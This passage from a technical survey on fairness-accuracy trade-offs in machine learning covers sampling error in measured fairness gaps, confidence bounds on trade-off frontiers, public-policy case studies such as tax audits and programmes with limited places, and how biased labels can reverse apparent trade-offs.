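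For text, nobody appears to have published a comparison with Cruz and Hardt's controls. A researcher could start with the Jigsaw comments that Chuang and Mroueh used, post-process the most accurate unconstrained classifier, and compare it with Fair Mixup at equal gaps. Group membership would be less of an obstacle there, because the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions, which a filter can often detect from the text.

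## Sampling error on the test set

A test set is a sample, so a model's gap on it differs from its gap in the population. The difference is often larger than the improvements that papers report. Two methods with the same true gap will almost never have the same measured gap, so one will rank above the other in a table of results by chance.

### The standard error of a gap

Suppose that a model selects a share p_A of group A and a share p_B of group B in the population. In a random sample of n_A people from group A, the measured share varies around p_A with a variance of p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A. The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add up. The standard error of the demographic parity gap, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is therefore

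√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B).

If both groups have a true selection rate of 0.3 and the test set has 200 people per group, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is √(0.21/200 + 0.21/200) = 0.046. About one test set in twenty will therefore show a gap above 0.09, even though the true gap is zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 4,200 people per group. Enlarging only one group helps less, because the smaller group then contributes most of the error. With 200 people in one group and 20,000 in the other, the standard error is still 0.033.

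### Why measured gaps are too large on average

The signed difference between two selection rates is correct on average because errors in opposite directions cancel. Taking the absolute value stops them from cancelling, since +0.04 and −0.04 both become 0.04. If the true gap is zero and the errors are normally distributed, the measured absolute gap averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error, which is 0.037 in the example.

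The bias fades as the true gap grows, because the sign of the measured difference is then nearly always right. With a standard error of 0.046, the averages are

| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.056 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 |

With 200 people per group, a method that removes a true gap of 0.02 completely would lower the measured gap by only 0.003 on average. The bias is therefore worst at the fair end of a trade-off curve, where the best methods are compared. It also distorts comparisons between papers whose test sets differ in size. A perfectly fair model would have an average measured gap of 0.037 with 200 people per group, but 0.012 with 2,000.

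*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the same bias affects the common summaries of differences across many groups. For the variance of a rate between groups, the paper derives an exact correction, which subtracts the average squared standard error of the groups' rates.

Bootstrap confidence intervals are calculated by drawing many new samples, with replacement, from the test set. This resampling adds noise to that already in the test set, so Lum and colleagues correct for both. They simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups, with a true rate of 0.8 in every group, and repeated this 1,000 times. With no correction or only one, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance between groups, which was zero. With both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals contained it. On the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true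 positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero.

With two groups, a simpler remedy is to bootstrap the signed difference and take absolute values only at the end. An interval from −0.03 to 0.09 for the signed difference then becomes an interval from 0 to 0.09 for the absolute gap. Bootstrapping the absolute gap directly would almost always give a lower limit above zero, even for a perfectly fair model.

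### Why equalised odds is noisier

True positive rates use only the people whose true label is positive, and one group may have few of them. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.7 in both groups, with 500 positives in group A and 50 in group B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.21/500 + 0.21/50) = 0.068, and the average measured gap is 0.054 even though the true gap is zero.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 people in group A, a quarter of them positive, and 500 in group B, a tenth of them positive. If the model has a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups and selects 25% of A and 16% of B, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is 0.019, less than a third of the standard error of the equal opportunity gap. In *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits on synthetic patient data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) therefore treat the number of positives in the smaller group as the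 effective sample size for equalised odds.

Combining the two differences adds to the bias. If neither rate truly differs, the larger of the two measured differences averages 0.80 × √(a² + b²), where a and b are their standard errors, and their sum averages 0.80 × (a + b). Here b is 0.016, so a fair model would have an average measured equalised odds gap of 0.056 if the gap is defined as the larger difference, and 0.067 if it is defined as the sum.

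### Choosing a model by its test results

Suppose ten penalty strengths all produce models with a true gap of 0.10, and each measured gap has a standard error of 0.046. If the errors were independent, the smallest of the ten measured gaps would average about 0.03. A researcher who picked that model would report a reduction of about two-thirds that does not exist. Models tested on the same people share much of their error, so this bias is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of models tried.

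The same thing happens when a researcher picks the best random seed or training epoch by its test result, or keeps only the points that no other point dominates on the test data. A method tried with more settings has more chances of a good test result by luck, so the error can favour one method over another.

The remedy is to choose the model on validation data, measure it once on the test data, and report that result even if it is disappointing. The validation result should not be reported in its place, because it has the same bias. When data are scarce, researchers can instead use nested cross-validation, in which they set aside each part of the data in turn, choose λ using only the rest, and test on the part set aside.

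### One split, many splits and many seeds

When every method is tested on one fixed split, a quirk of that split can favour the same method in every run. Repeating the experiment won't reveal this unless the split changes too, so many researchers average over random splits. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, reports averages over 20 runs, each with a new split into 70% training and 30% test data.

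Train-test splits of the same data set overlap because they all draw on the same people. Averaging over more splits gives a more stable figure for that data set, but it cannot remove the error from having only one data set.

The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the runs by √20, ignores the overlap between splits. If the results of any two splits have a correlation of 0.3, equal to the share of the data in each test set, the true standard error is about three times as large. In *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023) apply a similar correction to cross-validation with K parts. They add the counts of correct and incorrect decisions from all K parts and divide by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between parts. With ten parts and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 people in German Credit count as 526 independent ones.

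The measured gap depends on the make-up of the test set as well as its size. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared eight fairness methods on samples of 512 people from Adult. The average demographic parity gap was 138% larger when the samples kept the natural mix of people than when they were balanced. Results from the two kinds of sample therefore aren't directly comparable, even if both papers say they used "the Adult test set".

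Variation across random seeds measures differences between training runs, which are separate from sampling error on the test set. Suppose a researcher trains a method with ten seeds, tests all ten models on the same 200 people per group, and finds that the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard error of their mean across seeds is only 0.003, but the shared test set can add an error close to 0.046. To cover both sources of error, the researcher can pick a seed at random and resample the test set in each round of the bootstrap. FFB's standard deviations reflect a mixture of the two.

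### Paired differences

Separate error bars on two models' gaps can hide a real difference between them. Two models tested on the same people make many of the same decisions, and the sampling error from those shared decisions cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the other, leaving only the error from people on whom the models disagree.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 people in each of two groups, A and B. The first model selects 33% of A and 27% of B, and the second selects 31.5% of A and 28.5% of B. Their demographic parity gaps are 0.06 and 0.03, with 95% intervals of 0.032 to 0.088 and 0.002 to 0.058. The intervals overlap, so a reader might conclude that the models are indistinguishable.

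The two models' decisions can also be compared person by person. In group A, the second model rejects 2% of the group whom the first accepts, and accepts 0.5% whom the first rejects. In group B, these percentages are swapped. This comparison gives a standard error of only 0.005 for the difference between the gaps. The 95% interval for the improvement therefore runs from 0.020 to 0.040, so the second model clearly has the smaller gap.

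A paired bootstrap works for any measure, including AP. In each round, the researcher draws one sample of people from the test set, computes the measure for both models on that sample, and records the difference. Roy and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting a trained model in 48 paired runs. Group thresholds reduced the equalised odds gap in all 48, by 0.285 on average (95% interval 0.252 to 0.313). Recalibrating the scores separately for each group reduced the gap in only 19, and its average effect was indistinguishable from zero.

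Pass-or-fail verdicts are especially easy to change when the gap is near the limit. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models and test records fixed and changed only how the computer did the calculations. One language model failed a test of demographic parity by sex, with a gap of 0.057 against a limit of 0.05. With 8-bit numbers, the gap fell to 0.042 and the model passed, but it also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu held the number of people selected constant, the model failed again. For every verdict that changed at the original thresholds in the study, the gap's sampling interval already included the limit.

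### One model for the whole curve

Taufiq and colleagues put intervals around the frontier itself, meaning the smallest achievable gap at each level of accuracy. They first trace a curve using little compute, by training a single network that takes λ as an extra input. Each training batch uses a new random λ between 0.000001 and 10, both as the input and in the loss, so the network learns to handle the whole range.

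Inside the network, two small additional networks turn λ into a scale and a shift for each internal feature:

new feature = scale(λ) × old feature + shift(λ).

Changing λ moves the trained model along the curve without retraining. In theory, a large enough network of this kind performs as well as separate models trained at each λ. In Taufiq and colleagues' experiments, the network's curves were consistent with those of separate models.

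#### The upper bound

The next step uses calibration data held out from training. Suppose that at some λ, these data give 97.5% confidence that the model's accuracy is at least 82%, and 97.5% confidence that its gap is at most 0.12. Both statements then hold with at least 95% confidence. If they do, the smallest gap achievable with at least 82% accuracy is at most 0.12, because this model meets both limits.

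This argument holds even if the network is poorly trained, because a poor network only makes the upper bound looser. Any method whose true accuracy and gap lie above the bound has room for improvement.

#### The lower bound

A lower bound on one model's gap is not necessarily a lower bound on the smallest gap achievable at that accuracy. Even with strong evidence that the model's gap is at least 0.06, another model with the same accuracy could have a gap of 0.02. A valid lower bound on the smallest achievable gap has to subtract Δ from the model's lower bound, where Δ is the difference between the model's gap and the smallest achievable one. Nobody can observe Δ.

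Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ by training a few ordinary models at randomly chosen values of λ. If any of them beats the single network on the calibration data, they reduce the lower bound by the largest shortfall. With two extra models, this changed the lower bound for only two of their twelve curves, both on the Adult dataset. They also prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grow, but the proof assumes a model that solves the constrained training problem exactly, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

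The lower bound is therefore only as reliable as the extra models. In one appendix table, 80% of separately trained models fall below the bound for equalised odds on COMPAS, even after the adjustment. In another table, which uses a more conservative type of interval, 10% do. Either the first figure is a misprint or that bound was too high. In a synthetic test with a known frontier, all four types of interval tested contained the true curve.

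The 95% confidence applies to one point on the curve at a time, so the chance of an error somewhere on the curve is higher than 5%. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) uses a related definition of the frontier. It derives the large-sample distribution of an estimate of the whole frontier, along with tests of how far a given algorithm lies from it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends such tests to data where outcomes are known only for the people selected.

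#### The same model on two halves of COMPAS

Taufiq and colleagues showed why the intervals matter by splitting 2,000 COMPAS calibration cases at random into two halves and drawing a trade-off curve for the same trained model on each. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve had visibly larger gaps than the other. If the curves had come from two papers, readers would have concluded that one method was better, but both curves lay inside the intervals. The curve for a deliberately undertrained model, stopped after 20 passes through the data, lay above the intervals, so the intervals could still be used to detect a real deficiency.

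### How many results are suboptimal

Taufiq and colleagues then tested existing methods on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and the Jigsaw comments, for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. They counted how many of each method's results lay above the upper bound. In a second count, they also allowed for sampling error in the method's own accuracy and gap.

| Method | Suboptimal | Suboptimal, allowing for the method's own error | Approximate training time for a curve |
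|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% | 40 × 100 minutes |
| Post-processing | 35% | 23% | 95 minutes + 40 × 10 minutes |
| Gap penalty on log scores | 33% | 25% | 40 × 100 minutes |
| Reductions approach | 21% | 18% | 40 × 90 minutes |
| Gap penalty on log-odds | 14% | 11% | 40 × 100 minutes |
| Kernel density penalty | 3% | 0% | 40 × 85 minutes |
| Gap penalty on scores | 2% | 2% | 40 × 100 minutes |
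| One model with λ as an input | 0% | not given | 105 minutes |

The kernel density penalty smooths the distribution of scores so that the gap in actual decisions becomes differentiable. The bounds came from the same model, so the zero in the last row is not an achievement.

In the second count, adversarial training drops from first place to third, and more than half of its results that were judged suboptimal no longer are. The figure for the reductions approach is doubtful in both columns. The detailed results cover it only on Adult and COMPAS, where the share of its results that were suboptimal ranges from 17% to 90% across six figures, with a simple average of 55%.

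A full set of 40 models takes about 67 hours. The single model takes less than two hours, or about five with the two ordinary models added for the lower bound.

### The apparent clash over post-processing

Post-processing was suboptimal in 35% of cases, which seems to contradict Cruz and Hardt, who found that post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative. However, the experiments differ in at least three ways.

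Cruz and Hardt chose the most accurate of 1,000 models, usually a gradient-boosted one. Taufiq and colleagues post-processed one standard classifier without a comparable search. They used logistic regression for Adult and COMPAS, a small image network for CelebA and BERT for the comments. Logistic regression may be too restricted for post-processing to work well, as in Woodworth and colleagues' examples.

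The data sets also differ in size. Adult has 48,842 people and COMPAS has 6,172, while each of Cruz and Hardt's main tasks has 0.6 to 2.3 million. The algorithms differ too. Cruz and Hardt solved a linear programme over each group's ROC curve, while Taufiq and colleagues used the Randomized Threshold Optimizer, which adjusts a trained model's predictions to meet a chosen limit on the gap.

The Adult experiment suggests that group thresholds as such were not the problem. In that experiment, λ can only rescale and shift the log-odds of a logistic regression. This leaves the ranking of people unchanged unless the scale turns negative, so moving along the curve means moving one threshold shared by everybody. A shared threshold is a special case of separate group thresholds, so the best group thresholds for the same scores could not do worse, apart from sampling error. Yet between 50% and 67%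 of the post-processed results on Adult were suboptimal. The likely causes are a worse base model, an algorithm that missed the best thresholds, or both. Running Cruz and Hardt's procedure on Taufiq and colleagues' models would show which.

### Tests that adapt to the size of the group

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether the gap between a group and everyone else could be due to chance. Auditors often use a fixed limit instead, calling a model unfair if its gap exceeds, say, 0.1, whatever the size of the group. The paper's method counts the people selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it divides the gap by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

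For smaller counts, the normal approximation is unreliable, so the method switches to a Bayesian calculation. It adds one imaginary person to each of the four counts, draws many sets of plausible selection rates, and computes the gap for each set. It reports a violation if the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero. The imaginary people matter in tiny groups. For example, if a model rejects all four members of a group, they raise the group's estimated selection rate from zero to 1/6.

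Some groups are too small for a test to detect a disadvantage, even if the model rejects every member. If a model rejects 90% of the whole population, a group needs at least 35 members. A group of 35 treated like everyone else would have all its members rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025), which is the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the sizes below such limits a "no-power zone".

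Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random splits of COMPAS and of Adult. For one small group in COMPAS, the gap exceeded a fixed limit of 0.1 in about half of the splits but was never significant under the adaptive test. For one large group in Adult, the gap stayed below 0.1 but was significant under the adaptive test.

Consistency is a weak argument for significance testing when data are scarce, because a test with too little data will consistently find nothing. A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is fair, and in a very large group even a trivial gap can be significant. A confidence interval is more informative than the test result because it shows which gap sizes are plausible. Testing many groups also creates false alarms. The Adult dataset has 40 combinations of race, age band and sex in this study, so testing each at the 5% level would flag about two even if the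 model treated all 40 alike. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged.

Roy and colleagues also compared 15 ways of dividing patients into groups, such as by insurance or income. The size of the equalised odds gap was only loosely related to how often the gap was statistically significant (rank correlation 0.56). Dividing each gap by the smallest gap detectable with the data raised the correlation to 0.78.

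### Do published rankings survive resampling?

Nobody appears to have counted how often published rankings of trade-off curves stay the same on a new test sample. Barrainkua and colleagues come closest. They reran published comparisons of support vector machines (SVMs), some with post-processing and some with a training method called FERM that builds in fairness. They used the counts of correct and incorrect decisions in each group to calculate the probability that the apparent winner really was better on both accuracy and the equal opportunity gap, treating differences within 0.01 on both measures as a tie.

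| Data | Apparent winner: accuracy, gap | Apparent loser: accuracy, gap | Probability that the winner is better on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Linear SVM: 0.805, 0.05 | Non-linear SVM, post-processed: 0.805, 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Adult | Non-linear SVM: 0.84, 0.07 | FERM: 0.83, 0.09 | 0.41 |
| German Credit | FERM: 0.73, 0.05 | Non-linear SVM, post-processed: 0.71, 0.11 | 0.31 |
| German Credit | Linear FERM: 0.69, 0.05 | Linear SVM, post-processed: 0.61, 0.15 | 0.23 |
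| German Credit | Non-linear SVM, post-processed: 0.71, 0.11 | Linear SVM, post-processed: 0.61, 0.15 | 0.14 |

These probabilities are low partly because a classifier has to win on both accuracy and fairness at once. In the first row, the accuracies were tied, and there was a further probability of 0.69 that the linear SVM was fairer but less accurate. The probability that it had the smaller gap was therefore about 0.99, so the ranking by fairness was secure.

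The German Credit results are more troubling. In the fourth row, the apparent loser had a 0.22 probability of being better on both measures, almost the same as the apparent winner. In the last row, the apparent loser's probability was 0.32, more than twice the apparent winner's. Wider uncertainty alone would not normally reverse the order, so the rerun probably produced different averages from the published ones. The five comparisons were chosen as illustrations and can't give a general failure rate, but they show that a lead of several points on a data set of 1,000 people may mean very little.

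Bias tests for language models have a similar problem. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten bias tests to ten language models, and the tests agreed no better than chance on which model was most biased. For two of the tests, scores on one half of the test hardly correlated with scores on the other half (−0.09 and 0.04), so the disagreement is partly due to noise within the tests.

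## Evidence from public programmes and from corrected labels

Most of the experiments so far used benchmark data sets, and no organisation acted on their predictions. In four public policy problems, separate thresholds for each group removed most of the disparity with almost no loss of precision. However, a study of US tax audits found a steep loss of revenue. These results all treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If the records are biased against one group, a model can lose measured accuracy while making better decisions.

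### Four programmes with limited places

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, studied four problems in which an organisation can help only a fixed number of cases. Three came from their projects with government agencies. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for their classrooms.

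| Programme | Predicted outcome | Cases | Base rate | Places | Groups defined by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 61,192 | 12% | 500 | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 4,593 | 43% | 500 | Neighbourhood income |
| Dropout prevention, El Salvador | Pupil does not return next year | 801,242 | 25% | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
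| Help for DonorsChoose projects | Project misses its funding goal | 210,310 | 24% | 1,000 | School poverty |

The study measured accuracy as precision among the top k cases, where k is the number of places in the programme. It measured fairness as recall disparity, one group's true positive rate divided by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means equal opportunity. The researchers trained every model on earlier periods and tested it on later ones, as an agency would have to.

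Models chosen for precision alone had recall disparities of 30% to 100%. The methods for reducing them gave very different results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the group attribute | Helped partly with DonorsChoose and dropout, did nothing in housing, slightly widened the disparity in mental health |
| Resampling the training data | Some of six strategies helped with DonorsChoose and dropout, none gave fair results in the other two |
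| Constraint during training | Slightly narrowed the disparity in three programmes, clearly widened it in dropout |
| Picking a fairer model from the same search | Cost nearly half the precision with DonorsChoose, left a ratio of 1.27 in mental health, failed in housing |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Removed most or all of the disparity in all four, with negligible loss of precision |
| Best model for each group, plus group thresholds | Similar to group thresholds alone |

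Training a separate model on each group's data also worked in three programmes, but in housing, which had by far the fewest cases, it lost considerable precision and reversed the disparity. Adding group thresholds to the other methods also made them fairer, but no combination was more precise than thresholds alone.

### A constraint at the wrong threshold

The training constraint limited the difference in false negative rates between the groups to 0.0001, which is equivalent to limiting the equal opportunity gap. But the constraint applied at the classifier's usual decision threshold, a score of 0.5, whereas the programmes select the k highest-scoring cases.

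Suppose each group contains 100 truly positive people. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts 60 of them in each group, so it meets the constraint. The programme runs out of places at a score of 0.8, and only 30 of group A's positives and 10 of group B's score that high. The recall ratio is then 3, although training worked as intended.

Lamba and colleagues attribute the result to this mismatch and do not generalise it to all training-time methods. They tested only one such method, and it was not a penalty on mean scores. Such a penalty could fail in the same way, though, because equal mean scores do not ensure equal selection rates.

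*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) benchmarked ten methods on census data, predicting who has public health insurance and comparing people by sex, by age and by race. Which method did better depended on whether the output was a yes-or-no decision or a score. For decisions, Cruz and Hardt's group thresholds kept every group's selection rate within 10% of the overall rate, with 77.5% accuracy compared with 78.8% for the unconstrained network. No penalty method met the same limit. For scores, the projection penalty of Buyl and colleagues did better, matching the unconstrained network's AUROC of 81.2%. Group thresholds reached only 68.0%, probably because yes-or-no outputs sort people into just two ranks.

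### Why precision hardly fell

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, examined how much precision is lost in the same four problems when each group has its own threshold. They used one cohort to work out how many places each group needed for equal recall, then applied those numbers to a later cohort. In a first test with the mental health data, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points across all the models (standard deviation 0.87).

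Precision differed by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes, and the p-values ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. Because there were so few time periods, the small size of the differences is more convincing than the p-values.

A small example shows why the loss can be so low. Suppose a programme has 500 places, and each of two groups contains 600 people who need one. The model's top 500 include 151 of these people from group A and 101 from group B, so precision is 50.4% and the recall ratio is about 1.5. The programme then replaces the 50 lowest-scoring people selected from A with the next 50 from B. All of them are close to the cut-off, where about half of the people need a place. If the swap removes 26 people who need a place from A and adds 24 from B, the programme selects 125 such people from each group. Recall is then equal, and precision has fallen by only 0.4 points, to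 50.0%.

Rodolfa and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and expect larger losses where a programme has more places or where one group is much harder to predict. But when they varied the number of places in the mental health programme, they found essentially the same precision with and without the adjustment at every size.

The adjustment was less reliable for small groups. In the mental health data, recall had been 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, and the adjustment made the two nearly equal. The recall ratio for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of each cohort, varied much more over time.

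The four-programme studies use real agencies' data, features and limits on places, so they are more relevant to such programmes than a benchmark is. They measure who would have received help, but not whether the help worked equally well for everyone. Like the crime records discussed earlier, jail bookings depend partly on policing, and Lamba and colleagues warn that a fairness measure based on such records will not detect any bias in them.

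### Tax audits as a counterexample

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, studied how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could choose which tax returns to audit. They used data from 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014. Unlike random audits, ordinary audits reveal errors only among people who already looked suspicious.

Black and colleagues used classifiers to predict whether a taxpayer had understated their tax by more than $200, and assumed that the IRS could audit 0.644% of returns. More flexible models were more accurate but shifted audits further towards people on low and middle incomes, although misreporting rises with income. Standard methods for achieving equal true positive rates and equalised odds across income groups reduced some of the disparities, but at what they call "a steep cost to revenue".

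The IRS can audit a far smaller share of cases than most of the four programmes can take on, so limited capacity alone does not guarantee a small loss. How success is measured probably matters more. Two taxpayers who are equally likely to have made an error may owe very different amounts, so auditing one instead of the other can lose a lot of revenue even if precision barely changes.

Black and colleagues then trained a model to predict the amount of unpaid tax instead of whether there was an error. This moved audits towards high earners and raised more revenue than even the unconstrained classifier. Much of the apparent conflict between revenue and fairness therefore came from predicting the wrong quantity. A penalty sweep on the original classifier could not have revealed this, because every model in the sweep would still have been trained to predict errors.

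Even random audits are imperfect labels. Black and colleagues cite earlier research showing that these audits underestimate tax evasion by people with high incomes.

### How biased labels can reverse a trade-off

Suppose two groups, A and B, are the same size and alike in every relevant way. In each, people's true probabilities of being positive are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The record-keepers miss a random 20% of the true positives in group B and make no other mistakes. Someone in B with a true probability p of being positive then has a probability of 0.8p of being recorded as positive.

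A model that perfectly predicts the records accepts people whose recorded probability is at least 0.5, which in group B means a true probability of at least 0.625.

| Rule | Thresholds on true probability (A, B) | Demographic parity gap | Error on the records | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on the records | 0.500, 0.625 | 0.125 | 26.9% | 25.8% |
| Most accurate on the records with no gap | 0.556, 0.556 | 0 | 27.2% | 25.3% |
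| Most accurate in truth | 0.500, 0.500 | 0 | 27.5% | 25.0% |

Closing the gap raises the measured error by 0.35 percentage points but lowers the true error by 0.47. A researcher who had only the records would therefore wrongly report a trade-off. Of the three rules, the one with the lowest true error has the highest measured error. Parity only partly corrects the problem, since the second rule still accepts too few people in both groups.

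Biased labels distort the equalised odds gap as well. Under the first rule, the true positive rates are 0.75 in A and 0.61 in B, and the false positive rates are 0.25 and 0.14. Some of the people recorded as negative in B are really positive, so B's false positive rate appears to be 0.22, and the difference in false positive rates appears to be 0.03 instead of 0.11.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), deliberately changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative strongly affected that group's true positive rate on every data set. Even weak label bias had a sizeable effect on fairness, and label bias mattered considerably more than having few examples of the group.

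### Simulations with known bias

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan argued that researchers accept label bias as a reason to build fair models but forget about it when they measure accuracy. To test the consequences, they needed both biased and unbiased labels, so they generated some data from scratch and added bias to COMPAS, treating its original records of reoffending as the truth.

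One of the fair classifiers used a squared gap penalty. The measure of accuracy was a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for both classes, averaged over ten data sets or random splits. Fair classifiers sometimes scored lower than the unconstrained one when evaluated on the biased labels, but they scored higher on the unbiased labels, and this advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

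These results rely on the assumption that true labels do not depend on group membership, which Wick and colleagues call "we're all equal". COMPAS violates it, so for the main tests they removed cases until the groups had equal base rates. When they kept the original difference, fairness lowered accuracy even on the unbiased labels, and raised it only once they had added enough label bias.

*Unlocking Fairness* also simulated selection bias, by including fewer positive cases from one group in the training data. The gap penalty then overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group, because the training data showed a difference that was absent from the test data. Calculating the penalty on a separate set of unlabelled people avoided this. One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer objected that this solution assumes the unlabelled data are fair, and that the experiments were synthetic. The reviewers recommended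 the paper for its ideas, although they were dissatisfied with its experiments.

*How to be fair?* (2024) argues that label bias and selection bias should lead to different results, and it disputes part of Wick and colleagues' interpretation. They report that reweighting the training examples fails under selection bias, whereas the 2024 paper concludes from the same experiments that reweighting addresses selection bias but fails on label bias. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of bias is present before choosing a remedy.

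### Correct labels with noisier features

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, instead assume that the labels are correct and that the features are less informative for one group, perhaps because of past differences in opportunity. Their theory covers equal opportunity, mainly when the groups have equal base rates, and assumes unlimited data.

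In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, they average 4 among positives and 0 among negatives. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 4 and 1, so the two classes overlap more. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 and 2.5, with error rates of 2.3% and 6.7%. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 gives both groups the same true positive rate but raises the disadvantaged group's error rate to 9.1%.

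Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an "ideal" distribution of features for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In this example, it could be one where the disadvantaged group's negatives average 0, like the other group's. The cut-off of 2 would then have an error rate of 2.3%.

The loss on the existing data is still real, because the labels are correct and the extra false positives are mistakes about actual people. The ideal distribution describes what would happen if the features were equally informative for both groups, and several distributions can satisfy the theorem.

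Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature makes the classes easier to separate if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features lack. In the example, they add a second test on which the disadvantaged group's positives average 2 and its negatives average 1. This lowers the fair rule's error in that group from 9.1% to 7.3%.

### Pupils with two sets of labels

Real data sets with both a biased and a less biased label are rare. Defrance and colleagues used one with 856 pupils. It contains people's guesses about whether each pupil would succeed at school, based on some of the pupil's features, and the actual outcomes. They trained models on the guesses and tested them on both sets of labels, averaging over five random seeds with different splits. They defined the groups by sex and parents' education.

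Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guessed labels, as in most benchmarks, but more accurate when measured against the actual outcomes. The methods with the best trade-off on the guessed labels tended to do worse on the actual outcomes, so a ranking based on those biased labels would have favoured the wrong methods.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real people produced the biased labels, but it comes from one small data set. Even if all 856 pupils were available for testing, in two equal groups with selection rates near one half, the demographic parity gap would have a standard error of about 0.034. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual outcomes may also contain some bias.

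The guesses also contain ordinary mistakes, so anything that stops a model from fitting them too closely might improve its predictions. Comparing the fairness methods with an equally strong penalty unrelated to sex or parents' education would show how much of the improvement came from fairness.

### Moving the data to an assumed fair world

Where no second label exists, researchers can try to construct one. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define a fair world as one in which group membership has no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. Two existing methods approximate this world by changing the data. Roughly speaking, they give a person at the 30th percentile of debt in the disadvantaged group the debt of someone at the 30th percentile in the other group. They also adjust the outcomes.

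Leininger and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on the original data with a penalty on the score version of the demographic parity gap, at 11 strengths. In 25 simulations of lending, a stronger penalty lowered AUC on the original test data but raised it on data from the simulated fair world and on test data adjusted by either method.

They repeated the experiment on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The pattern was the same, though the changes in AUC were small. They then trained models without a penalty on each version of the data:

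| Data used for training and testing | Demographic parity gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.191 | 0.716 |
| Adjusted by the first method (fairadapt) | 0.011 | 0.712 |
| Adjusted by the second method (warping) | 0.006 | 0.713 |

The almost equal AUC values cannot show that fairness was achieved without losing accuracy, because they come from tests with different labels. The rise in AUC on adjusted data is also weak evidence, because both methods remove the difference between the groups from the test labels, which favours a model trained to ignore that difference. AUC could rise in the same way even if the adjustment changed the wrong people's outcomes.

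The simulations are more informative than the mortgage data because the fair world is known in the simulations. The mortgage results depend on the assumed causal graph, as Leininger and colleagues acknowledge. They treat every effect of race on the outcome as unjust, including effects through debt, so someone who considers debt a legitimate criterion would need a different adjustment. The outcome in the mortgage data is the lender's decision, so the data also do not show who would have repaid.

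### Two explanations for the same records

In the earlier example with missed positives, the recorded base rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The records would look the same if there were no missed positives and group B's true base rate were 0.4. In that case, closing the gap would raise the true error by 0.35 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.47. More data from the same source could not distinguish the two explanations, because the features, groups and recorded labels would look the same under both.

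The main reply to those who say the trade-off disappears is that their claim is true only under some models of label bias, and researchers seldom observe the bias directly. Wick and colleagues accept this and leave practitioners to judge whether the assumptions fit their data. Anyone who reports a loss of accuracy as real faces the same uncertainty, because that conclusion assumes that the recorded labels are correct.

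Evidence from another source, such as random audits, a second set of labels or later outcomes, can help. Without it, a developer can calculate how much bias would reverse the result. In the example, demographic parity reduces the true error if the records miss more than about 10% of group B's true positives. People who know how the records were compiled can then judge whether that many omissions are plausible.
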